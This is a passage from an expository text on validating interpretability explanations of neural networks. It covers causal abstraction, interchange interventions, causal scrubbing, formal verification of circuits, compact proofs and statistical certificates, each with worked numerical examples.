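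The same example shows why a value map may have to leave some states undefined. Taken literally, "the units are equal" would match B1 = 1 to the pair (0.3, 0.3). The next layer would add these values to get 0.6, as if the inputs had differed by 0.6, and the surrogate's prediction could fail. No input produces that pair, because at least one of the two units is always zero. The surrogate is therefore valid only if the map is restricted to pairs the network can produce.

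### Implementing a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to answer an older philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that a system implements a computation when its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics, eventually including Putnam, objected that such mappings are too easy to find, because with enough freedom someone can label the successive states of almost any object with the steps of a program.

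Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a computation also determines what would happen if one of its states were different. Programmers rely on this when they debug code by changing a variable and following the consequences. A Turing machine has the same causal structure, in which the variables are the tape cells at each moment and an intervention holds a cell fixed. An exact transformation must hold under every intervention in the chosen set, which an arbitrary labelling of the states an object happened to pass through is not guaranteed to do.

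The "No Computation without Abstraction" principle requires that the computation be a constructive abstraction of the system or of a translation of it. A translation describes the same system with different variables and loses no information. For example, a circuit could have the same inputs and output as the logic circuit above but different wires between them. Wire D1 carries 1 if A1 = A2, wire D2 carries the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No wire carries B2, which is 1 if A3 = A4. But B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so a translation can use B1 and B2 in place of D1 and D2. Setting B1 to 1 then means fixing D1 at 1 and rewiring D2 so that it depends only on A3 and A4.

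Whether this circuit compares the pairs separately is debatable, but trained networks seem to need some translation between their activations and the circuit's variables. Geiger and others had earlier examined a network that had learned to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). They could not find the logic circuit in the network when they treated groups of neurons as the variables, but they found it after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer.

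The principle is also relevant to the earlier worry that a system may contain information it does not use. On the account that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Suppose A3 and A4 record whether two faces are smiling. If both are smiling and an experimenter sets B2 to 0, the circuit treats the expressions as different and gives the wrong answer. This intervention tests all three conditions, while a probe tests only the first.

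The principle is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to implement a computation. Some philosophers hold that a computation must also be about something, a view that Jerry Fodor expressed as "no computation without representation". The principle also doesn't limit how contrived a translation may be.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

An exact abstraction satisfies the consistency equation without error. Few surrogates for trained networks do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate causal abstraction as the practical aim of interpretability research on large models. For one matching pair of interventions, the error is the discrepancy D between the surrogate's result and the system's translated result. Some researchers average this error over interventions, while others take the largest error.

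Abstractions can also form chains. For example, a model of a processor's instructions simplifies a model of its logic gates, which simplifies a model of its transistors. If every link is exact, so is the whole chain. For approximate links, Méloux and colleagues prove that the chain's average error is at most the sum of the links' average errors, provided that D is the total variation distance and the interventions sampled at each level are compatible. If the two links in the processor example had average errors of 0.02 and 0.03, the average error between the instruction model and the transistor model would be at most 0.05.

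Geiger, Potts and Icard define an explanation as faithful to the degree that it is an approximate causal abstraction. They treat several other methods as special cases. If supplying an input counts as an intervention, LIME compares two models that each have only an input and an output. Removing a concept from a network's activations, as in amnesic probing, is another special case. Describing the methods in the same terms makes it easier to see which interventions each leaves out. LIME, for instance, never sets an internal variable.

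### Interchange interventions on an adding network

Writing down a value map for a neural network is difficult, because nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations means "the running total is 9". An interchange intervention avoids the problem by taking both values from ordinary runs. A post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, using three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The proposed surrogate computes

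S = x1 + x2, then output = S + x3.

The hypothesis to test is that L3 plays the role of S. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run both models on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. Both output 9, and S is 4 in the surrogate.
2. Run both on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. Both output 15, and S is 9.
3. Run the surrogate on the base input again, but with S set to 9. It outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the base input again, but with L3 set to its value from the source run. If the network also outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test.

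Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs agree. For example, networks A and B both add x1, x2 and x3 perfectly by outputting L1 + L3. In network A, L3 = x1 + x2 and L1 = x3. In network B, L3 = x2 + x3 and L1 = x1. The table covers all the swaps between three inputs.

| Base | Source | Surrogate | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | [4, 5, 6] | 14 | 14 | 12 |
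| [1, 3, 5] | [2, 1, 4] | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| [4, 5, 6] | [1, 3, 5] | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| [4, 5, 6] | [2, 1, 4] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [2, 1, 4] | [1, 3, 5] | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| [2, 1, 4] | [4, 5, 6] | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Network A agrees with the surrogate in all six tests, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. Network B agrees in two of six, or 33 per cent, although its ordinary outputs are always right. Those two agreements are accidental, because x1 − x3 is −2 for both [4, 5, 6] and [2, 1, 4]. An experimenter who used only those inputs would have accepted the wrong hypothesis.

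The test doesn't depend on how L3 encodes the total, because the experimenter can copy the activation without interpreting it. If L3 were seven times the sum x1 + x2 and the output neuron divided it by seven, network A would still score 100 per cent.

### Searching for an alignment

In the example, the investigator already suspected L3. Usually the investigator has to search for an alignment, a proposal about which parts of the system correspond to which surrogate variables. Even in the adding network, there are 12 ways to assign separate, non-empty groups of hidden neurons to S and to a second variable that holds x3. In a layer of 100 neurons, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways.

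Researchers narrow the search with quicker methods. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, they use attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to the output, to rule out components that contribute nothing. They use probes to find components that encode the right information. In network A, attribution would eliminate L2, and a probe for x1 + x2 would point to L3. Interchange interventions then test the candidates. Probes suit this role because a false lead wastes only the time needed to test it.

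A search over groups of neurons fails if every neuron mixes several variables. Suppose a surrogate has variables a and b, and the network stores them in two neurons as

n1 = a + b, n2 = a − b.

Copying n1 from another run changes both variables. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activations that separates them. Here the rotated coordinates are (n1 + n2)/√2, which is proportional to a, and (n1 − n2)/√2, which is proportional to b. Suppose the base run has a = 1 and b = 2, so the neurons are at 3 and −1, and the source run has a = 5 and b = 7, so they are at 12 and −2. The experimenter rotates both states, copies the first coordinate from source to base, and rotates back. The neurons end up at 7 and 3, the values for a = 5 and b = 2. In a real network the right rotation isn't known beforehand, so the method adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until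 the network's outputs after such interventions match the surrogate's as closely as possible.

A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that encode a symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. A linear search would miss that code. As of August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model, but this is only modest evidence that such codes are rare, because most searches had assumed linearity. Allowing nonlinear maps would widen the search, but a flexible enough map can fit almost any surrogate.

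Researchers who are free to change the network can train the alignment into it. Interchange intervention training adds the swapped runs to the ordinary training examples. The network learns to output 9 for [1, 3, 5], and also to output 14 when L3 comes from the run on [4, 5, 6]. The method is useful for building a network with a known structure, but it does not help explain one that already exists.

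### Perfect accuracy with wrong intermediate variables

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, whereas the consistency equation covers every variable. A surrogate can therefore score 100 per cent and still be wrong about the intermediate variables. The surrogate with m = 3x from the opening section is an example. It is invalid under the investigator's declared value map, but the score doesn't reveal this because interchange interventions copy activations without using that map.

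A surrogate can also contain variables that have no counterpart in the system. Suppose L2 is always 0 in network A, and we give the adding surrogate an extra variable P that records whether S is even. We match P to L2 and let nothing depend on P. Copying L2 from one run to another changes nothing in the network, and copying P doesn't change the surrogate's output, so the accuracy stays at 100 per cent. But the surrogate fails the consistency equation, because no value map can turn a constant 0 into "even" for some inputs and "odd" for others.

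Geiger and colleagues had a practical reason to compare only outputs, which are already in the same units in both models and need no translation. Checking the intermediate variables requires explicit maps between the two models' values, which someone must specify or learn from data.

### Causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstractions

Two related methods make different compromises. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the first, causal scrubbing, a test that Gao and colleagues' circuits did not fully pass. It intervenes only on the system and uses the surrogate to determine which swaps of activations should make no difference. If the surrogate depends on x1 and x2 only through their sum, S, then L3's activation on [1, 3, 5] should be interchangeable with its activation on [2, 2, 9], because S is 4 for both. The experimenter makes many such swaps at once,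 replaces activations that are irrelevant under the surrogate with activations from random inputs, and checks whether the system's average performance stays the same.

Causal scrubbing also treats each path through the network separately. If a neuron feeds two later neurons, each of them can receive its value from a different input, a combination that ordinary interchange interventions cannot produce. This makes the test stricter, but the number of paths, and so the amount of computation, can grow exponentially with the size of the surrogate. Using averages makes the test more lenient, because the average does not change if the swaps raise the score by 1 on half the inputs and lower it by 1 on the rest.

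An investigator tests a locally consistent abstraction one step at a time. The investigator specifies or learns a value map for each surrogate variable, then checks that computing a step in the system and translating the result with these maps gives the same answer as translating first and computing the step in the surrogate. The final outputs must match without translation, because otherwise a map could send every output to the same value and make any surrogate pass.

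Each of these methods accepts some surrogates that another rejects. Three small cases are enough to show this.

- **Carrying everything.** The system is network A. In the surrogate, L1 and L3 each hold all three inputs, and the output is the sum of the numbers in L3. Causal scrubbing permits swaps only between identical inputs, so nothing ever changes and the surrogate passes. An interchange intervention on L3 exposes the error, since with base [1, 3, 5] and source [4, 5, 6] the surrogate predicts 15 and the network gives 14.
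- **One of two copies.** The system copies its input x to p and q and outputs their average. The surrogate includes only p. Each step is correct in ordinary runs, because p already equals the average, so a local check on those runs passes. If x is 1 and p comes from a run with x = 5, the surrogate predicts 5 but the system gives 3.
- **An invented variable.** This is the surrogate with the even-or-odd variable P. Both methods that look only at outputs accept it, but a local check rejects it because L2 cannot supply the value of P.

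| Surrogate | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency | Full consistency equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying everything | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| One of two copies | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| An invented variable | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The full equation rejects all three, so it is the strictest test, but it isn't the best for every purpose. Someone studying one mechanism that contributes to an output may be content with a surrogate that includes p and leaves out q. Methods that follow an intervention all the way to the output also penalise small errors that grow. If a system doubles its state at every step, an early error of 0.001 exceeds 1,000 after 20 doublings. A local check would record only the 0.001, which is a fairer measure of how well the surrogate describes each step but a poor guide to how accurate its predictions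 are.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues propose a score, the Causal Abstraction Error, that estimates violations of the consistency equation by sampling. They define it in two directions:

- **Top-down:** draw an intervention on the surrogate, then draw one of the matching interventions on the system.
- **Bottom-up:** draw an intervention on the system, then use the abstraction map to find the matching intervention on the surrogate.

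In both directions, the score is the average over draws of

D(surrogate's result, translated system's result),

where each draw also includes values for the outside inputs and noise. The investigator chooses which surrogate variables the result covers, so the score can include intermediate variables as well as outputs.

Top-down and bottom-up sampling give zero error to the same surrogates, but they can give different scores to an imperfect one. Suppose a part of the system takes whole-number values from 0 to 9, and the surrogate maps 9 to "high" and every other value to "low". The surrogate predicts correctly after "low" but is off by 1 after "high". Top-down sampling picks "high" half the time, which gives an average error of 0.5, while bottom-up sampling picks 9 a tenth of the time, which gives 0.1. A score therefore means little unless the investigator also reports the direction of sampling.

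Each draw first picks how many variables to set, then which ones, then their values. When a system has redundant parts, setting several variables at once can reveal errors that single changes miss. Suppose a system makes three copies of an input bit and outputs the majority. In the surrogate, the output depends directly on the input, and the copies have no effect. Changing any single copy doesn't change the majority, so the surrogate passes every test that sets only one variable. Changing two copies flips the system's output but not the surrogate's.

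### Testing the parts left out

A surrogate leaves out most of the system, and the consistency equation as it stands only covers interventions on parts that belong to some surrogate variable. Other measures of causal abstraction leave the modeller's decision about which parts are relevant largely untested. Méloux and colleagues test that decision by also overwriting every unmapped variable in some of their draws. They add Gaussian noise to continuous variables, add −1, 0 or 1 at random to whole numbers, and redraw bits at random. These variables have no counterpart in the surrogate, so nothing changes there, and any resulting shift in the system's translated output counts as error.

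One of their experiments shows why this unmapped-variable test is necessary. The surrogate is a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y. The system has two further bits, a and b, which the surrogate leaves out. Its equations are

m = x, y = m OR (a XOR b),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. In normal operation a and b are both 0, so y = m and the surrogate is right about every input. The table shows what happens when x is 0 and an experimenter sets the two bits.

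| a | b | a XOR b | y in the system | Y in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bits a and b affect y only when exactly one of them is 1. Both are 0 in every ordinary run, so zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling leave them unchanged. Interchange interventions on m don't reveal the effect for the same reason. Setting both bits to 1 also leaves y unchanged. To detect the effect, the experimenter has to vary a and b independently while m is 0, because y is always 1 when m is 1.

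Random redrawing makes the two bits differ half the time. If m is 0 in half the runs, a quarter of the draws that disturb a and b will expose the link. If half of all draws disturb them, one draw in eight will expose it, and 23 draws give a 95 per cent chance of at least one mismatch. In the experiment, both versions of the Causal Abstraction Error detected the faulty surrogate as the number of draws grew, but the same scores consistently missed it without the unmapped-variable test.

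The surrogate wrongly implies that a and b have no effect on y, so an engineer who relied on it could unexpectedly change y by switching on a alone. If a and b are always 0 under P_U, the link plays no part in the behaviour under study, and the error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict y on those inputs. The objection that a test covers irrelevant behaviour is stronger against random perturbations in general, because they can push a system into states it would never reach by itself. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues found that this raised the error of a correct surrogate.

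## Proofs, bounds and statistical certificates

Tests of circuits and causal abstractions usually cover only a sample of inputs and interventions, so a surrogate that passes ten thousand tests may still fail the next one. Some researchers therefore think a valid explanation should support a guarantee.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that explanations should be proved correct, because popular methods that treat a model as a black box can return an explanation that fits both an approved loan application and a declined one. A logic-based explanation lists features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with a guarantor, and otherwise approves only people with a high income and no debts. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, "has a guarantor" is a complete explanation,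 but "has a high income" is not, because the model would decline someone with a high income, debts and no guarantor.

Readable models need this analysis too. A decision tree might test income first and then, on both branches, approve everyone who has a guarantor. The path to approval includes the income test, although income makes no difference for these applicants. Marques-Silva reports that such redundancy in decision trees can be arbitrarily large.

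### Verifying a network against a simpler specification

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification on every permitted input. A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs, and determines whether any input in the set produces an unacceptable output. To verify a surrogate, the investigator can define an output as unacceptable if it differs from the surrogate's by more than a tolerance δ. If no input produces an unacceptable output, the surrogate is accurate to within δ on the whole set, including inputs that nobody has run.

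Exact verification can take a lot of computation because of the network's nonlinear units. A ReLU unit is either on or off, so 50 of them can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of states, or about 10¹⁵. The network is linear and easy to check within each combination, but an exact verifier may have to consider a large share of the combinations.

Verifiers save time by calculating bounds instead, and these can be loose. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range will bound it between −1 and 1. Over many layers, this looseness can make a bound useless. Marques-Silva points out that theoretical hardness often overstates the practical difficulty, since modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. Current verifiers still cannot handle the largest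 neural networks.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The proof covers every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. A second kind of proof keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the ablated parts take any activations they could have on a region of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of replacement value.

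The experimenters tested small image classifiers. They deleted components from the full network one at a time, keeping each deletion if the remaining circuit still agreed with the full network. One version of the search checked agreement on sampled inputs, while the other required a proof of agreement. The table shows the results for the first kind of proof.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that met the standard | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
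|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits all met the standard because the search accepted only circuits that did. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that the proved ones needed only a few more components. A single bad input anywhere in the region makes a circuit fail, so a circuit that fails may still be accurate on average.

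Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can look minimal even when a smaller one exists. In their toy network, the output is the XOR of six components, which compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2. The first three components form a faithful circuit that stops being faithful if any one is removed, yet the first component alone is also faithful. A search that deletes one component at a time can therefore stop at the larger circuit.

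The problem arises because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under three conditions: the circuit must pass both kinds of proof, the ablated parts may vary over at least the whole input region, and any mixture of their permitted activations is also permitted. The one-at-a-time search then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. A separate calculation gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some experiments the search found a circuit of this size, which proves that no smaller circuit is faithful.

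### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starts, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. In the researchers' explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

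A proof here is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, together with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The program assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot push the guaranteed accuracy above the model's true accuracy.

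The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. A second proof uses the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on a larger set of sequences built from them. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. They also wrote 100 shorter, subcubic proofs that use more of the explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

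| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. The cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. For proofs shorter than the cubic one, the guaranteed accuracy drops much more.

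The averaging trick shows how knowledge of structure can tighten a bound. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (z − y), where y runs from 0 to 10 and z from −1 to 1. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, which is too low because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. If we know that the second term depends mainly on y, we can move its average over z, which is −y, into the first term. The terms become 0 and z, and minimising them separately gives −1, the exact minimum.

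*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. Accuracy and simplicity conflict, so neither is a sufficient score alone. One explanation is clearly better than another if it gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate explanations give tighter bounds. Among proofs that approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose scores were closer to that pattern.

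Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account of how the neurons work together. Their program uses an explanation to construct an idealised network, then checks whether the real network is close enough to give the same answers. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the difference between the two networks can change that lead by at most 4, the real network must also be right.

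The researchers tried both explanations on 100 trained networks. The coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0 per cent. The new one guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, and checking it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. The researchers inspected these networks and found that many did not have the structure the explanation described, so the failed proofs had revealed a real gap in their understanding.

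However, a weak bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. The coset account makes correct observations about individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. They also think interventions can appear to support a wrong explanation. When they repeated the interventions used to support the coset account on a network where that account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

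### Guarantees without understanding

A guarantee about a system can hold without helping anyone understand it. The brute-force proof gives the tightest possible bound but explains nothing. Similarly, the proof for a verified circuit establishes that certain components are enough, but not what they compute.

Defenders of compact proofs reply that a short proof has to exploit real structure because it has too few steps to check every case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) counts brute-force checking as zero understanding. The paper studies transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP layer by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral whose value points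 to the right answer. They could therefore bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without trying all 3,481 pairs. Their minimum standard for a useful bound is only that the error be smaller than the quantity being approximated.

The reply is persuasive about brute force, but it leaves two problems. First, a short proof might exploit a regularity that no person finds meaningful, and Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs did not produce qualitatively new insights. Second, the bounds concern accuracy, not the surrogate's internal variables. The surrogate with m = 3x from the opening section has the same output formula as the system, so a short proof about outputs could use either one.

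Compact proofs also work less well as models grow. Gross and colleagues found that they could approximate each of several weight matrices with little error, but their worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee useless. They suspect that such errors often don't accumulate for reasons that have no short explanation.

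### Heuristic explanations and surprise

One response is to stop assuming that errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 0.01 could add up to 1, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded Gross and colleagues' work, proposed a method based on similar reasoning in 2022. A heuristic estimate treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and then accounts for it.

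The centre's researchers have proposed judging an explanation by how much surprise it removes. The total surprise is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. Both are measured in bits, where an event with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit and one with probability 1/32 has a surprise of 5 bits.

For example, suppose a small network has five inputs, each +1 or −1. Two hidden units each compute a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights of +1 or −1, and switch on if the sum is positive. The network outputs 1 if exactly one unit is on, which happens for all 32 input combinations. Each unit is on half the time, so if the units were independent, the output would be 1 half the time. The observed outputs therefore have a surprise of 32 bits, one for each combination.

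The explanation is that the second unit's weights are the exact opposites of the first's, so one unit is on whenever the other is off. Five random weights would all be opposites with probability 1/32, so this coincidence counts as 5 bits. Given the explanation, the outputs are no longer surprising, and the total falls from 32 bits to 5. A list of all 32 outputs would also remove the surprise, but the list itself would take 32 bits, leaving the total unchanged. The score therefore favors short explanations, much as the compact-proof approach favors short proofs.

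In this example the explanation is also a proof. In a large network it usually would not be, and an estimate that missed an important connection could be badly wrong. Heuristic explanations avoid compounding worst-case errors by giving up certainty.

### Statistical certificates

Another option is to keep sampling but quantify the uncertainty in the result, as Asiaee does in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The investigator specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the system and the surrogate agree and 0 if they don't. The certificate is a range that contains the true average score with a chosen level of confidence.

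If the investigator fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of

sample average ± √(log(2/α) / 2n),

where α is the permitted chance of error. For 1,000 tests and α = 0.05, this is ±0.043. But researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good. Each look is another chance for a lucky run to mislead them, so the overall chance of error exceeds 5 per cent.

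A confidence sequence corrects for this by giving a range after every test, with at most a 5 per cent chance that any of the ranges is ever wrong. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability, α, among all possible stopping points, allowing 6α/(π²n²) at the nth test, which adds up to α over all tests. After 1,000 tests the range is ±0.095, about twice as wide as before, but the investigator can stop at any time.

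A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the investigator can reject any value for which this happens. Suppose the value is 0.8 and the gambler always bets half the money held. Each agreement multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.1, so 32 in a row take it past 20 units.

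Asiaee tested both versions on simplified copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One copy kept 256 of the 512 hidden units, chosen because their activations varied most. When each unit's value had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the copy agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. The betting method certified at least 90 per cent agreement after 64 tests, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When the chance of replacement was 50 per cent, agreement fell to about 69 per cent, so a certificate for one distribution of interventions may not apply to another.

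The method also lets investigators concentrate on likely failures without changing what they estimate. If they choose an intervention twice as often as the declared distribution would, they give each result half the weight. In Asiaee's experiments, this approach generally slowed the certification of good surrogates and did not consistently expose bad ones faster than ordinary sampling.

Asiaee studied a circuit in GPT-2 small for identifying indirect objects, restoring parts of it in runs on corrupted prompts. After 357 tests, Asiaee certified that restoring thirteen heads recovered at least 95 per cent of the normal behaviour. Shi and colleagues had rejected a circuit for the same task using hypothesis tests of three other criteria. These results are compatible, because recovering a behaviour does not show that a circuit is complete or free of unnecessary parts. Asiaee says the certificate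 makes the estimate reliable but cannot establish that the score measures the right thing.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to certify that a model agrees with a system on every permitted intervention, not just on average. The method starts with a set of candidate models that all match the observations. It repeatedly chooses an intervention on which two candidates disagree, applies it to the system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention within a set cost limit separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate agrees with the system on every intervention within that limit. On images of coloured three-digit numbers, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

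Without the condition on the original set, the procedure can certify a wrong model. Suppose the candidates are the models with m = 2x and m = 3x from the opening section, the investigator compares only z, and the system computes z = 2x + 3 directly from x without using m. When x is 2 and the investigator sets m to 6, the first candidate predicts 9 and the second predicts 7. The system gives 7, so the procedure discards the first candidate, certifies the second and stops. Setting m to 0 would have exposed the mistake, because the second candidate predicts 3 and the system still gives 7.

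Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure in networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Some certificates were invalid, and the procedure did not reveal this. Twenty more random interventions refuted 69 per cent of the certificates that covered the bypassed unit.

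## Validity relative to a purpose

Before a certificate can establish that a surrogate agrees with a system 95 per cent of the time, someone has to decide which questions to ask and what counts as agreement. Pragmatists make these decisions part of the definition of validity. For example, a railway map that shows the stations in the right order but distorts the distances is valid for working out where to change trains, but not for judging whether it would be quicker to walk. On the pragmatist view, there is no further question of whether the map is valid in itself.

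### The interpretability task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formalizes this view by defining an interpretability task as a probability distribution μ over queries, an admissible class ℰ of surrogates, and a discrepancy D. The expected error L(e) of a surrogate e is the average discrepancy introduced in the opening section, taken over queries drawn from μ. The best surrogate is the member of ℰ with the lowest expected error, and that lowest error is called the residual error.

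Suppose the system computes y = x², the queries cover x = −1, 0 and 1, and the class contains only straight lines. Under squared error, the best line is y = 2/3, with an expected error of 2/9, or about 0.22. The line y = 1 has an expected error of about 0.33. A better line could remove 0.11 of that, but reducing the other 0.22 requires allowing curves. The paper suggests similarly estimating the residual error of linear features to settle arguments about whether networks represent concepts along straight directions.

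Several familiar scores are special cases.

| Score | Queries | Admissible class | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | The value of a property on ordinary inputs | Linear functions of the activations | Classification error |
| Circuit faithfulness | The output when everything outside the circuit is ablated | Subgraphs of the network | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | The output after copying a state from another run | Alignments between surrogate and network | 0 if the outputs match, 1 if not |

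Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). Network B in the adding example scored 33 per cent, so the surrogate's expected error was 67 per cent.

Probe accuracy is based on queries that include no interventions, so it is the wrong measure for a claim that the network uses a property. Circuit faithfulness fits the formula less neatly because the ablation depends on the circuit being scored, which means different circuits are scored on different queries. One solution is to make the intact network's output the prediction target and treat the ablation as the way a circuit produces its prediction. All circuits are then scored on the same queries, but those queries are purely observational.

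*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that once an investigator specifies all three parts of the task, finding the best surrogate is an objective problem. People can want different things from an explanation and still agree on which surrogate best serves a stated purpose.

### Two purposes and two surrogates

Take the system from the opening section, m = 2x and z = m + 3, and two surrogates:

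- Surrogate A: m = 3x, z = (2/3)m + 3.
- Surrogate B: m = 2x, z = m + 4.

A gets z right for every x but has the wrong m. B has the right m, but its z is always 1 too high. The discrepancy is the absolute difference in z.

A is the better surrogate for predicting z from x, because its expected error is 0 and B's is 1. B is better for controlling z by setting m to 3, 6 or 9, equally often, because its error is still 1 while A's errors are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. If a fraction p of the queries are interventions and the rest are predictions, A's expected error is 2p and B's is 1, so A is better only when p is below one half.

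The conflict disappears if the class of candidate models also includes the system's own equations, which are right for both purposes. But with a large network, the investigator has ruled out an exact copy as too complicated to be an explanation, and every remaining candidate is inaccurate in some way.

### Idealisation and toy models

Scientists routinely use models they know are false in detail. The philosopher Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that such idealisations help people understand the world, because ignoring most of the influences on a phenomenon can reveal the pattern that interests them. Researchers with different interests need different patterns. Will Fleisher applied the idea to explainable AI in 2022, arguing that surrogates, treated as idealised scientific models, can misrepresent a system and still give genuine understanding of it. He was answering the objection that a surrogate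 only rationalises its target's behaviour if it works differently from the target.

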